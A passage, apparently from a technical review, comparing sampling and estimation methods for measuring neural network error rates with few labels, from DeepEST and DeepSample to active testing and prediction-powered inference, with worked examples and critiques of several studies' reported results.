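The gap was larger in the 2024 DeepSample experiments by Guerriero and colleagues. Their three CIFAR-100 networks had an average error rate of 39.2%, but the average estimate from the samples was 35.2%. More labels don't necessarily remove a bias like this. On two of the three networks, cross-entropy sampling had its lowest RMSE with 100 or 200 labels, even though the researchers tried up to 800.

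Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, also found it worse than random sampling. On classification tasks, its estimates were off by about 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for random sampling. It did better in three settings where they changed the mix of classes in the pool (1.1 points against 1.6), but they ran each of these methods only three times per budget.

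### One set of labels for two goals

In their 2021 experiments, Guerriero and colleagues ran DeepEST, which makes about a fifth of its draws uniformly at random, 30 times on each of the five networks, with 200 labels per run. They guided it with confidence, DSA, LSA, or the combined score of confidence and DSA. The table compares each version with random sampling:

| Data and error rate | Failures found with confidence, relative to random | Precision: confidence | Precision: DSA | Precision: LSA | Precision: combined |
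|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95% | 23.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Digits, 1.32% | 23.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 19.3% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 6.4% | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 29.5% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On all five networks, sampling by confidence found the most failures but gave less precise estimates than random sampling. On the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, its RMSE was about 4.4 points, compared with 1.6 for random sampling. The likely cause is failures on which the network was confident, since each one that DeepEST draws adds about 2.5 points to the estimate.

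The paper's abstract says that DeepEST detects 5 to 30 times more failures than existing methods. The two networks that classify digits were the only ones on which all four versions of DeepEST found at least 5 times as many failures as random sampling. On the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, the confidence version found 6.7 times as many, but the other versions found at most twice as many. On CIFAR-100, the confidence version found 2.3 times as many, and the LSA version found 1.2 times as many. On the less accurate CIFAR-10 network, the LSA version found no more failures than random sampling.

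Part of this difference arises because random sampling finds more failures when failures are common, which leaves less room for improvement. A random sample of 200 inputs from the CIFAR-100 pool contains about 59 failures, so even a perfect search, in which all 200 labeled inputs were failures, would find only 3.4 times as many. On the first digit network, a random sample contains 1.9 failures on average and the pool contains 95, so the limit is 50 times as many.

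The caption of the paper's comparison table swaps the symbols for these two ratios. For confidence against random sampling on the first digit network, the table gives 23.5 and 0.81. The definitions in the text and the failure counts confirm that 23.5 is the ratio of failures and 0.81 is the ratio of precision. A reader who followed the caption would wrongly conclude that confidence made the estimate 23 times as precise.

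### Why the combined score did so well on digits

The combined score gave by far the best estimates for the two digit networks. For the first network, it reduced the RMSE from about 0.75 points to 0.27, although it found only about 12 failures per run.

A rough calculation suggests how this could happen. It assumes that all 95 failures in the pool pass the combined score's threshold, and that inputs past the threshold are about equally likely to be drawn. For 160 search labels to find about 12 failures, about 1,300 inputs would have to pass the threshold. Each failure found would then add about 0.08 points to the estimate, and the estimate would vary by about 0.28 points from run to run, which is close to the measured value. Confidence alone selects a smaller group with a higher share of failures, but leaves many failures outside it.

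The true advantage may be smaller than the measured one, because 30 runs can easily miss a rare, large error. Suppose five of the 95 failures fall outside the group. DeepEST makes about 40 uniform draws per run, so each run has about a 2% chance of drawing one of the five, and all 30 runs have a 55% chance of missing them. These five failures would add enough variance to reduce the long-run relative precision from about 8 to between 2 and 3.

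For the second digit network, the random samples also varied more than theory predicts, with an RMSE of 1.0 points rather than the predicted 0.8. With the theoretical value, the relative precision of the combined score is about 11 instead of 17. This is still a large improvement, but the later studies that kept DeepEST's weights did not test the combined score again, since they used only single scores.

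DeepEST's advantage depends on failures being rare. If failures outside the suspicious group make up a quarter of the pool, about ten of the 40 uniform draws will select one. Each adds 2.5 points to the estimate, which varies by about 8 points from run to run. With the same 200 labels, an estimate from simple random sampling would vary by at most 3.5 points, whatever the error rate.

The results at other budgets fit this explanation. On the first digit network, the combined score's advantage was largest with the smallest budgets. On CIFAR-100, random sampling gave better estimates with 50 and 100 labels. Guerriero and colleagues note that DeepEST is particularly suited to rare populations, but the CIFAR-100 failures are not rare.

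### Eleven networks and eight methods

The 2024 DeepSample study by Guerriero and colleagues tested eight methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They used five budgets from 50 to 800 labels and ran each combination 30 times, totaling 33,000 runs. To get large pools of unseen images, they retrained the classifiers on less data. For example, they trained the digit networks on 7,000 images, which left 60,500 for the pool. Failures were therefore more common than in the 2021 experiments, at 5–10% for digits, 21–35% for CIFAR-10 and 34–43% for CIFAR-100.

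The table gives the average number of failures found with 200 labels. All the methods except random sampling use confidence:

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| GBS (strata, adaptive) | 28 | 68 | 86 |
| SSRS (strata, fixed allocation) | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| SUPS (proportional selection) | 70 | 107 | 144 |
| RHC-S (proportional, random groups) | 71 | 106 | 142 |
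| 2-UPS (proportional, by stratum) | 70 | 109 | 142 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |

Most of these methods estimated the error rate about as well as random sampling. SUPS found almost five times as many failures on the digits without a significant loss of precision, which is consistent with the equal-variance result for proportional selection. DeepEST and 2-UPS gave the worst estimates.

Confidence was less reliable on CIFAR-100, where failures were common even at high confidence. Random sampling, SSRS and GBS gave significantly better estimates there than the other methods. SSRS and GBS sample at random within strata, which limits the effect of any one misleading score.

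"No significant difference" is weaker evidence than it may appear. With 30 runs per method, the significance tests could easily miss a gain equivalent to 30% more labels. They also compared ranks rather than the sizes of the errors, so an estimate off by 40 points counted little more than one off by 10.

When 2-UPS used confidence scores on one digit network, its RMSE was by far the worst of the eight methods, but its median error was similar to the others'. The difference between 2-UPS and the other methods on that network was not statistically significant. A few runs had sampled failures on which the network was highly confident, and the large weights on those failures made the estimates very inaccurate. Similar outliers appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

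Outliers can also make a small budget look better than a large one. In theory, the RMSE of these unbiased designs with 800 labels should be about a quarter of the RMSE with 50. In five cases, the measured RMSE was lower with 50 labels than with 800. Three of these used 2-UPS, one used SUPS, and one used cross-entropy sampling, for which bias is another possible cause.

For example, suppose the digit pool contains 100 confident failures, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of selection per draw. The chance of selecting at least one of them in 30 runs is 26% with 50 labels each and 99% with 800 labels each. The smaller budget may appear to give steadier estimates only because the researchers didn't run it often enough to see its largest errors.

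### Which score worked best?

Guerriero and colleagues also counted how often each score gave the best result in the DeepSample experiments. For the classifiers, they compared the three scores in 270 combinations of network, method and budget:

| Score | Lowest RMSE | Most failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73 | 243 |
| LSA | 85 | 8 |
| DSA | 112 | 19 |

Confidence was clearly the best score for finding failures. The scores were much closer on estimation, where each would win about 90 times if the choice of score made no difference. The win counts also don't show how much better the winning score was.

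DSA may have done well partly because it kept the selection closer to random sampling. On CIFAR-100, SUPS found 97 failures when guided by DSA and 144 when guided by confidence, while random sampling found 78. A method that selects inputs almost uniformly will estimate the error rate about as well as random sampling, even if its score carries little information. We can't tell from the number of wins whether DSA's results come from this effect or from a real benefit of the score.

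LSA found the most large errors in the two steering networks. With 200 labels, SUPS guided by LSA found about 32 predictions per network that were off by at least 12.5 degrees. Random sampling found 18 for one network and 10 for the other. The autoencoder scores did only slightly better than random sampling, finding 18–19 and 11–12.

LSA also gave the lowest RMSE in 35 of 60 comparisons for the steering networks, but the error depended heavily on the sampling method. For one network, the median error was 0.4% when SSRS used LSA and 4.2% when 2-UPS used it.

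### Estimates without the weights

The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues appears to show that DeepEST estimates accuracy very poorly. They compared 15 selection methods on film reviews, Android apps, steering data and images of digits. They used 13 networks, budgets of 50 to 200 labels, and pools with several kinds of changed data, for a total of 1,640 scenarios. On classification tasks, DeepEST was off by an average of 22.68 percentage points, compared with 1.97 for random sampling.

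The reported figures show that Zhang and colleagues took the raw share of failures among the selected inputs as DeepEST's error estimate, without the weights that correct for its uneven selection. For the LeNet-5 digit network, DeepEST found an average of 34.75 failures over the four budgets, which averaged 125 labels, so the raw share was 27.8%. Subtracting the true error rate of 1.3% leaves 26.5 points, close to the reported error of 26.35. The small difference arises because averaging the shares from each budget isn't quite the same as dividing the average number of failures by the average budget. The paper's formula also calculates accuracy directly from the selected inputs, without weights.

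The steering results also fit this explanation. DeepEST used LSA there and found barely more failures than random sampling (about 39 versus 38), so leaving out the weights made little difference. Its average error was 1.95 points, compared with 1.6 for random sampling.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST did badly on classification because it selects too many failures. This explains the error in the raw share of failures, but DeepEST's weights are meant to correct for that selection. The 22.68 points are the error without the weights and don't measure DeepEST's accuracy.

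Methods that only rank the pool have no weights to apply, and their raw shares were off by 36 points for DeepGini and 73 points for DSA. Two methods that choose diverse inputs were off by about 2.2 points, which was no better than random sampling on average. They did better in an additional test with 500 to 1,000 labels on one film-review network, where their errors were 0.4 and 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for random sampling.

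### A suspiciously good result for DSA

Zhang and colleagues recommend DSA for finding failures in classifiers. Averaged over the 22 classification settings and four budgets, 105 of every 125 inputs it selected were failures, compared with 59 for DeepGini and about 16 for random sampling. On ordinary film reviews, between 93% and 99% of the inputs it selected were failures for all four networks. However, Weiss and Tonella had found that confidence ranked failures better than DSA on film reviews.

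It is hard to explain how 98% of the reviews DSA selected could be failures when the network has only two classes. When such a network is completely undecided, it should be wrong about half the time, and about half of DeepGini's selections on these reviews were failures. If DSA could reliably find reviews with a 98% failure rate, a developer could correct nearly all of those predictions without labels by switching "positive" and "negative".

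This result could occur if the program calculated DSA using the correct class instead of the predicted one. Suppose the network classifies a negative review as positive because the review's activation trace lies among those of positive reviews. With the predicted class, DSA is low because the nearest positive training review is close. With the correct class, DSA is high because the nearest negative training review is far away and the nearest positive one is close. Almost every failure would then get a high score, but the tester would need the labels to calculate the scores.

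Zhang and colleagues don't say which class they used, so this is still only a suspicion. If it's right, it would also affect their failure counts for DeepEST, which used DSA and confidence on the classification tasks.

Like Aghababaeyan and colleagues, they also counted each cluster of similar failures as one fault. DSA found 10.2 clusters on average, compared with 6.9 for DeepGini and about 2.7 for random sampling. The method that found more failures did not always find more clusters. On one film-review network, DSA found 123 failures in two clusters, while random sampling found 21 failures in four.

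However, the cluster counts contain errors. For one malware network, the paper lists 5.25 clusters for a method that found no failures. It also gives each of the 15 methods the same cluster count on two different pools of film reviews. The averages are therefore weak evidence about how many distinct faults each method finds.

Finding many failures did not help with retraining. Retraining on the inputs DSA selected reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while retraining on DeepGini's selections raised it by 3.6 points. DSA's worst results were on apps collected in 2018 and 2019, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points.

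### Sentiment and code

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues applied the DeepSample methods to a language model that classifies texts by sentiment, using three data sets. Random sampling was again among the most accurate methods for estimation, as was GBS. RHC-S was also among them when the score was entropy, and 2-UPS when it was confidence. SUPS, DeepEST and SSRS found the most failures. Entropy worked better than confidence for estimation, and both worked well for finding failures.

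The 2026 study by Asgari and colleagues covers 17 models that classify source code. Three detect code clones (pairs of programs that do the same thing), five detect security vulnerabilities, and nine detect technical debt, such as design problems that make code harder to maintain. The researchers compared random sampling with 12 other methods, each guided by seven different scores, and ran every combination 30 times.

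The table gives the RMSE in percentage points with 200 labels. Each range covers the seven scores:

| Method | Code clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| K-center | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| D² | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
| GBS | 1.9–3.0 | 2.4–3.5 | 3.2–3.7 |
| SUPS | 2.2–2.7 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.1–3.9 |
| SSRS | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 |
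| 2-UPS | 2.0–8.4 | 4.4–11.0 | 5.1–7.9 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 4.9–8.8 | 8.4–9.6 |
| RHC-S | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 |
| Pivotal | 11.6–18.9 | 22.2–26.0 | 15.9–32.7 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they appear to be averages over the models. The three clone detectors fail on 1%, 25% and 34% of inputs, so random samples of 200 should contain about 2, 49 and 69 failures. The median of these counts is 49 and their average is 40, but the paper reports 40.6 as the median.

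DeepEST's large errors match the earlier calculation, which predicts them when failures are common. The vulnerability models fail on 31–54% of inputs, and many of these failures probably fall outside the group that DeepEST searches. DeepEST still found more failures than random sampling. Guided by confidence, it found 76 versus 41 for clones, 102 versus 80 for technical debt and 95 versus 77 for vulnerabilities.

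SSRS did well with some scores and badly with others. For clones, its RMSE was 1.9 points with DSA but 4.7 with confidence, almost twice that of random sampling. This is probably because, as described earlier, SSRS gives few labels to strata in which the score hardly varies, even if many of their inputs are failures.

### Why did RHC-S do so badly?

RHC-S estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling in most of the DeepSample experiments. In the code study, its RMSE was two to five times that of random sampling. Asgari and colleagues do not explain this, but their failure counts suggest that the programs differ.

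SUPS, RHC-S, 2-UPS, systematic sampling and pivotal sampling all select inputs roughly in proportion to their scores. With the same scores and a very large pool, they should therefore find about the same number of failures. In the DeepSample experiments, SUPS, RHC-S and 2-UPS did so, with counts that differed by no more than three when they used confidence. On the clone data, which has 415,416 inputs, the five methods found these numbers with confidence:

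| Method | Failures found in 200 labels |
|---|---|
| Pivotal | 42 |
| SUPS | 44 |
| 2-UPS | 52 |
| Systematic | 60 |
| RHC-S | 83 |

These differences are too large to come from the designs themselves. The paper's description of RHC-S leaves out the random groups, as noted in the previous section, but that can't explain the differences. Even without the groups, RHC-S should find about as many failures as SUPS, because drawing without replacement from such a large pool is almost the same as drawing with replacement. The program seems to select high-scored inputs more often than the design requires, which will bias the estimates if the estimator does not account for it.

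The published results don't show where the difference arises, so they are poor evidence against RHC-S. They are also poor evidence against pivotal sampling, which found far fewer failures than systematic sampling even though both should select each input with the same probability.

### How large is the gain from stratifying?

K-center and D² sampling, which both stratify the pool by score, gave the best estimates for the code models. When Asgari and colleagues combined the results for all tasks and budgets, these two methods ranked significantly above the others.

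Their advantage varied with the task. On clones, random sampling needed 1.2 to 1.7 times as many labels to be as precise as K-center, depending on the score. On technical debt, the factor was 2.6 with DSA and 1.5 with confidence. On vulnerabilities, it was only 1.1 with DSA and 1.2 with confidence.

Part of the gain on technical debt may come from sampling without replacement rather than from the scores. According to the paper's summary of the methods, random sampling draws inputs with replacement, while K-center and D² draw them without it. This makes little difference for clones, but the technical-debt pool has only 1,255 inputs, so 200 labels cover 16% of it. Drawing without replacement would reduce the RMSE of random sampling from 3.4 to 3.1 points. K-center's advantage would then fall from 2.6 to 2.2 with DSA, and from 1.5 to 1.2 with confidence.

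The measured RMSE of 3.4 points is closer to the theoretical value for random sampling with replacement (3.35) than to the value for sampling without replacement (3.1). However, the paper's discussion section uses the formula for sampling without replacement, so it isn't certain which version the program ran.

Across all methods and budgets, LSA and MDSA ranked best for estimation, and margin and confidence ranked best for finding failures. DSA did well at estimation with 200 labels but less well at other budgets. These rankings include the methods with unexplained results, so they may not apply to a design that works correctly. Within K-center, the choice of score changed the RMSE by only 0.4 points on clones and 0.5 on vulnerabilities.

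The scores also take time to compute, because the tester has to run the model on the whole pool, whereas random sampling requires predictions only for the inputs that people label. Asgari and colleagues report that computing them for clone detection typically takes 19 seconds per 1,000 inputs, or more than two hours for the whole pool. For simple tasks, labelling 100 more random inputs could be cheaper than computing the scores, but probably not when each label requires a security analyst.

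K-center does not help a tester who also wants to find failures. Guided by confidence, it found 42 failures for clones, 80 for technical debt and 76 for vulnerabilities, almost exactly as many as random sampling. MCUCB guided by DSA found the most failures on technical debt, 126, but its RMSE was 4.0 points, compared with 2.1 for K-center with the same score.

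## Can a learned error predictor do better than a raw score?

Nearly all the scores in these experiments come from the tested network. A tester can instead use a second model to predict where the network will fail. Those predictions can guide the choice of inputs, as a raw score does, or be used directly to estimate the error rate, where a poor prediction does much less harm.

### Active testing

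*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) calls the second model a *surrogate*. The surrogate produces its own probability for each class, and the predicted chance of failure is 1 minus its probability for the class the tested model chose. Suppose the tested model labels a photograph "cat" with confidence 0.99, while the surrogate gives cat 0.30 and dog 0.70. The raw score, 1 − confidence, is 0.01, but the predicted chance of failure is 0.70.

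The tester draws one input at a time, with probability proportional to its predicted loss, and labels it. The tester can then retrain the surrogate with the new label before the next draw. Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum probability, so that a bad prediction can't produce a very large weight.

Inputs leave the pool once the tester has labelled them, so dividing each failure by its selection probability, as in sampling with replacement, would bias the estimate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that prevent this. Their method is LURE, the "levelled unbiased risk estimator". If draw k selects an input that had probability qₖ among the N − k + 1 inputs still in the pool, its weight is

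vₖ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − k) · [1/((N − k + 1) · qₖ) − 1],

and the estimated error rate is

θ̂ = (v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ)/n.

If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be selected, (N − k + 1) · qₖ and the weight are both 1. Inputs with a higher chance of selection get weights below 1, and those with a lower chance get weights above 1.

The ten-input pool that illustrated DeepEST makes a convenient example. The network fails on two of the ten inputs, and the tester draws three:

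| Draw | Input | Selection probability | Weight | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.100 | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | A | 0.502 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 3 | B | 0.825 | 0.15 | No |

The estimate is 0.32/3, or about 10.6%. DeepEST's formula gives about 10% for the same draws. That formula is the same as the "plain" estimator from which Farquhar and colleagues, who work in a different field, derived LURE.

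The plain version gives early draws too much influence. Even if the tester draws all three inputs uniformly, the plain version gives them weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, while LURE gives each a weight of 1. With 200 labels from a pool of 10,000, the plain weights would range from 1.02 to 0.98, so the choice between the two formulas hardly matters. Both formulas are unbiased even when the selection probabilities depend on earlier labels, provided that every remaining input could be selected at each draw.

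### Why the surrogate should be a different model

A copy of the tested model makes a poor surrogate because its predictions are always the same. Its predicted chance of failure is 1 − confidence, which is low for every confident error. A different model may predict differently on some of these inputs and so reveal the errors.

Kossen and colleagues mostly estimated *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. It penalises confident errors heavily. In one experiment they trained an ordinary image network on only 250 pictures of clothing. Sampling inputs according to the network's own entropy gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees. They think it did well because its predictions differed from the network's. For a digit network designed to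 give more reliable uncertainties, however, entropy did better than random sampling, and the random forest did not improve on entropy.

With ensembles as surrogates, active testing of networks trained on 50,000 images needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on clothing images and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The reported saving for accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar. Adding members to the ensemble seemed to help more than making each member larger, and five small networks did better than one large one.

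### Does drawing by predicted failure gain precision?

Kossen and colleagues select inputs with probability proportional to their predicted loss, because selecting in proportion to the true loss would make every estimate exact. But a surrogate can only give the probability that the network fails on an input. For estimating error rates, selecting in proportion to that probability is no more precise than simple random sampling, as shown earlier.

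There is one exception, for inputs that the surrogate can rule out completely. If only a share w of the pool has any chance of failure, the variance under proportional selection is

θ(w − θ)/n.

With an error rate of 4.9%, a fourfold reduction in variance requires w to be about 29%. The surrogate would have to mark the other 71% of the pool as certain to be correct, and be right about all of it.

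This makes the reported saving for accuracy on CIFAR-10 surprising. One possible reason for the saving is that averaging an ensemble's outputs makes its probabilities less extreme, which brings the selection closer to the square-root rule. The minimum probability has a similar effect.

Kossen and colleagues report *median* squared errors, which don't reflect rare large misses, so their results may also make the method look better than it is. In the earlier example with 9,000 low-scored and 1,000 high-scored inputs, proportional selection with the overconfident score had an RMSE of 4.3 points, compared with 1.5 for random sampling. But its median miss is only about 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 for random sampling, so it would look better in a comparison of medians despite being far less reliable.

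Log loss leaves more room for improvement because losses differ in size, but drawing inputs in proportion to expected loss is still too uneven. For a calibrated network with two classes, the log loss at a confidence of 0.50 is always 0.69. At 0.99, it is usually 0.01 but reaches 4.6 in one case out of a hundred, and averages 0.056. Active testing would draw the first input about 12 times as often as the second. The best ratio is only 1.5, because it depends on the average *squared* loss.

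### Language models as surrogates

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take a lot of computation for a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by putting a few labelled examples into the prompt of an existing language model, which then serves as the surrogate for the whole test. This model has to process each input in the pool only once.

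They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on five classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, subjective versus objective sentences, hate speech, and multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They again estimated log loss. On the first four tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in error relative to random sampling was 32%. Since they measured squared error, this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels. They describe reductions of 25–50% as typical. These figures also come from median squared errors, so they may hide rare large errors.

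The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion, and older Llama models worked for testing the newer Gemma. The tester can also choose inputs by the surrogate's own entropy, so that the tested model processes only the n labelled inputs instead of the whole pool. This matters when each answer is expensive. On the multiple-choice questions, active testing still did better than random sampling in most cases, but not in the hardest setting.

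The clearest failure came on film reviews, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels, which they found on 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses. The problem disappeared when they removed the 136 reviews with a loss above 3. If the model is confident and correct but the label is wrong, the review has a very small chance of being selected and a very large loss, so a single such review can ruin the estimate. The smaller surrogate worked on the same reviews without filtering, perhaps because it was less certain about them.

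Berrada and colleagues also wanted testers to be able to judge an estimate from a single run. They used the *bootstrap*, which draws n losses with replacement from the n weighted losses, averages them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The variance of these averages estimates the squared error. Nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained its true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most cases with at least 100 labels.

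The bootstrap can't account for a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain. In most runs of the overconfident example, it would give an error of about 0.35 points instead of 4.3. The method also has no theoretical guarantee, because the draws depend on one another.

### Strata for generated answers

In their 2026 work on approximate Neyman allocation, Liu and colleagues tried to extend active testing to models that write out an answer. They ran two versions of LURE with 100 labels on four benchmarks. One selected questions by the surrogate's average uncertainty about each token, the other by *semantic entropy*, which ignores differences in wording. Neither version beat random sampling on any benchmark.

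Semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning. If a small model answers a question ten times, giving B seven times and C three times, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten answers agree, it is zero.

Liu and colleagues blame LURE's failure on the large weights described earlier. The equal-variance result suggests that proportional selection would also have little to gain, even with an accurate surrogate, because each answer in their tests is either right or wrong. They also compared *mean* squared errors over 3,000 runs, which include the rare large misses that a median leaves out.

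Their own method puts all the questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divides the rest into four strata of equal size. If p is the average share of the small model's answers that agree with its most common answer in a stratum, the stratum's labels are proportional to its size times

√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75.

The square root lies between 0 and 0.5, so the whole expression lies between 0.75 and 1.25. A question in one stratum is therefore at most about 1.7 times as likely to be labelled as a question in another. This limits the possible gain, but it also keeps the harm from a misleading surrogate small.

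The savings were moderate but appeared on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Random labels | Labels for the same precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning questions) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

Small differences between versions of the method mean little. On MMLU-Redux with 100 labels, the approximate allocation had a lower error than the allocation based on the true standard deviations. This must be due to chance, because the allocation based on the true standard deviations is the best possible one for those strata.

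### Putting the predictions into the estimate

A tester can instead label a simple random sample and use the predictions only in the calculation. If fᵢ is the predicted chance of failure for input i, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of fᵢ over the whole pool) + (average of zᵢ − fᵢ over the labelled sample).

Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*, and many machine-learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference*. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies it to model testing.

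Even a bad predictor can give an unbiased result. Suppose its predictions average 10% over the pool and the true error rate is 4.9%. Over repeated random samples, zᵢ − fᵢ averages −5.1 points, so the correction removes the whole error on average, whatever its cause. This only works if the predictor hasn't learned from the labels used for the correction, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states explicitly. If it had memorised those labels, the correction would be zero.

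Apart from a small adjustment for sampling without replacement, the variance of the estimate is the variance of zᵢ − fᵢ over the pool, divided by n. With accurate predictions of 0.01 and 0.40 for the two groups in the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points. The overconfident predictions, with 0.001 in place of 0.01, also give 1.3 points, because the tester subtracts the prediction and such a small change in it makes almost no difference. The same mistake did severe damage under proportional selection because the tester divides by the prediction there.

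Reversed predictions, with 0.40 for the low-scored group and 0.01 for the high-scored one, would raise the standard deviation to 2.1 points. The tester can guard against this by multiplying every prediction by a number λ. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as one from the labels alone. With λ = 0, the predictions drop out. With the best λ, the variance is

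θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and failures over the pool. To halve the number of labels, ρ must be about 0.71. In the example it is 0.54, which saves 29%.

Such correlations are hard to achieve when failures are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimated failure rate when a language model judges each answer right or wrong. If the judge has seen a very large pool and the share of answers it marks wrong is close to the true failure rate, the variance is roughly d/n, where d is the share of inputs it misjudges. For the digit network with a 0.95% error rate, a judge with d = 2% would give a standard deviation of 1.0 point with 200 labels, worse than the 0.69 points from random labels alone. Without a suitable λ, the judge helps only if it makes fewer mistakes than the network it is judging.

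In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, random sampling with prediction-powered inference gave better estimates than both plain random sampling and LURE on every data set.

### Using predictions twice

*Active statistical inference* (Zrnic and Candès) uses predictions both to choose which inputs to label and to calculate the estimate. It labels input i with probability πᵢ. Every input adds its prediction fᵢ to a sum, and each labelled input also adds (zᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ. The estimate is this sum divided by N. When every πᵢ is the same, this is prediction-powered inference.

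The table shows the standard deviation in percentage points for the running example with 200 labels. The last row sets πᵢ proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)):

| Use of the predictions | Accurate | Overconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sampling) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Estimate only | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Selection only, proportional | 1.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
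| Selection and estimate | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey answers and proteins rather than failures. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference, which combines random sampling with predictions. Using predictions must therefore have reduced the number of labels by about 80% by itself, and better selection accounted for the rest of the reduction. The pattern was similar for proteins. Selection mattered more in an analysis of age and income in census data, where the method needed over 60% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference.

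Testers are unlikely to save 80% of the labeling when estimating error rates. Party affiliation strongly predicts whether a person approves of a politician, but testers are unlikely to have a comparable predictor for the few failures of an accurate network.

The surrogate can also be too weak at the start. When Zrnic and Candès trained the predictor on only ten survey responses, selecting people with it gave less precise estimates than selecting them at random and using the same predictions. Updating the predictor after every 100 responses reversed this, and the method then needed 30–35% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference. Li and colleagues used prediction-powered inference as the uniform baseline in their work on robust sampling, so the losses they found from poor uncertainty scores came from selection alone.

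### Predictions without a correction

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the correction. It averages the surrogate's predicted loss over the whole pool and uses the labels only to train the surrogate. The tester can then choose whichever inputs would improve the surrogate most, and needs no selection probabilities or weights. A better surrogate also improves the predictions for the entire pool, whereas LURE's early weights stay in the estimate even if the surrogate that produced them was poor.

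To test this, they trained a digit network on 2,000 images without any sevens and estimated its loss on a pool that included them. Their selection rule, XWED, favours inputs where more data could resolve the surrogate's uncertainty and where doing so would change the estimated loss. It chose many sevens at first and then moved on to other digits. Its estimates were better than those from LURE, whose errors sometimes jumped when a sampled image was ambiguous or had the wrong label.

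In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues used surrogates trained on 40,000 images from the same source as the pool and did not update them during the test. The surrogates' estimates used no test labels, yet they were more accurate than LURE's with up to 50 labels. Without updates, however, the method did badly in the experiment with the missing sevens. Berrada and colleagues also found it worse than LURE in most cases with their low-compute language-model surrogates.

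A biased estimate can be better when labels are few. In the running example, the overconfident predictions average 4.1%, which is 0.8 points too low. Simple random sampling would need about 700 labels to get its RMSE down to 0.8 points. But the reversed predictions average 36%, and the tester can't tell from the predictions alone which case applies.

Label-free methods carry the same risk. *Aries* estimates a model's accuracy on new data using labelled data from an earlier test. It assumes that the model is equally accurate on inputs at similar distances from its decision boundary. In tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with four models and 13 ways of altering the images, its estimates were off by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points. In 96 of 128 comparisons, it did better than methods that select and label some of the new data. For a model with a 10% error rate, a tester would need to label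 about 130 randomly chosen inputs to estimate accuracy with a standard error of 2.6 points.

Suppose a hospital's earlier test showed 99% accuracy far from the boundary and 60% close to it, and 20% of its new scans are close. Under the assumption behind Aries, accuracy on the new scans would be 91.2%. If a new scanner has reduced accuracy far from the boundary to 90%, the true accuracy is 84%, and collecting more unlabelled scans would not reveal the difference. The hospital could use the earlier failure rates as predictions and label 200 randomly chosen new scans. The average correction would then be about 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, which is enough to show that the old rates no longer hold.
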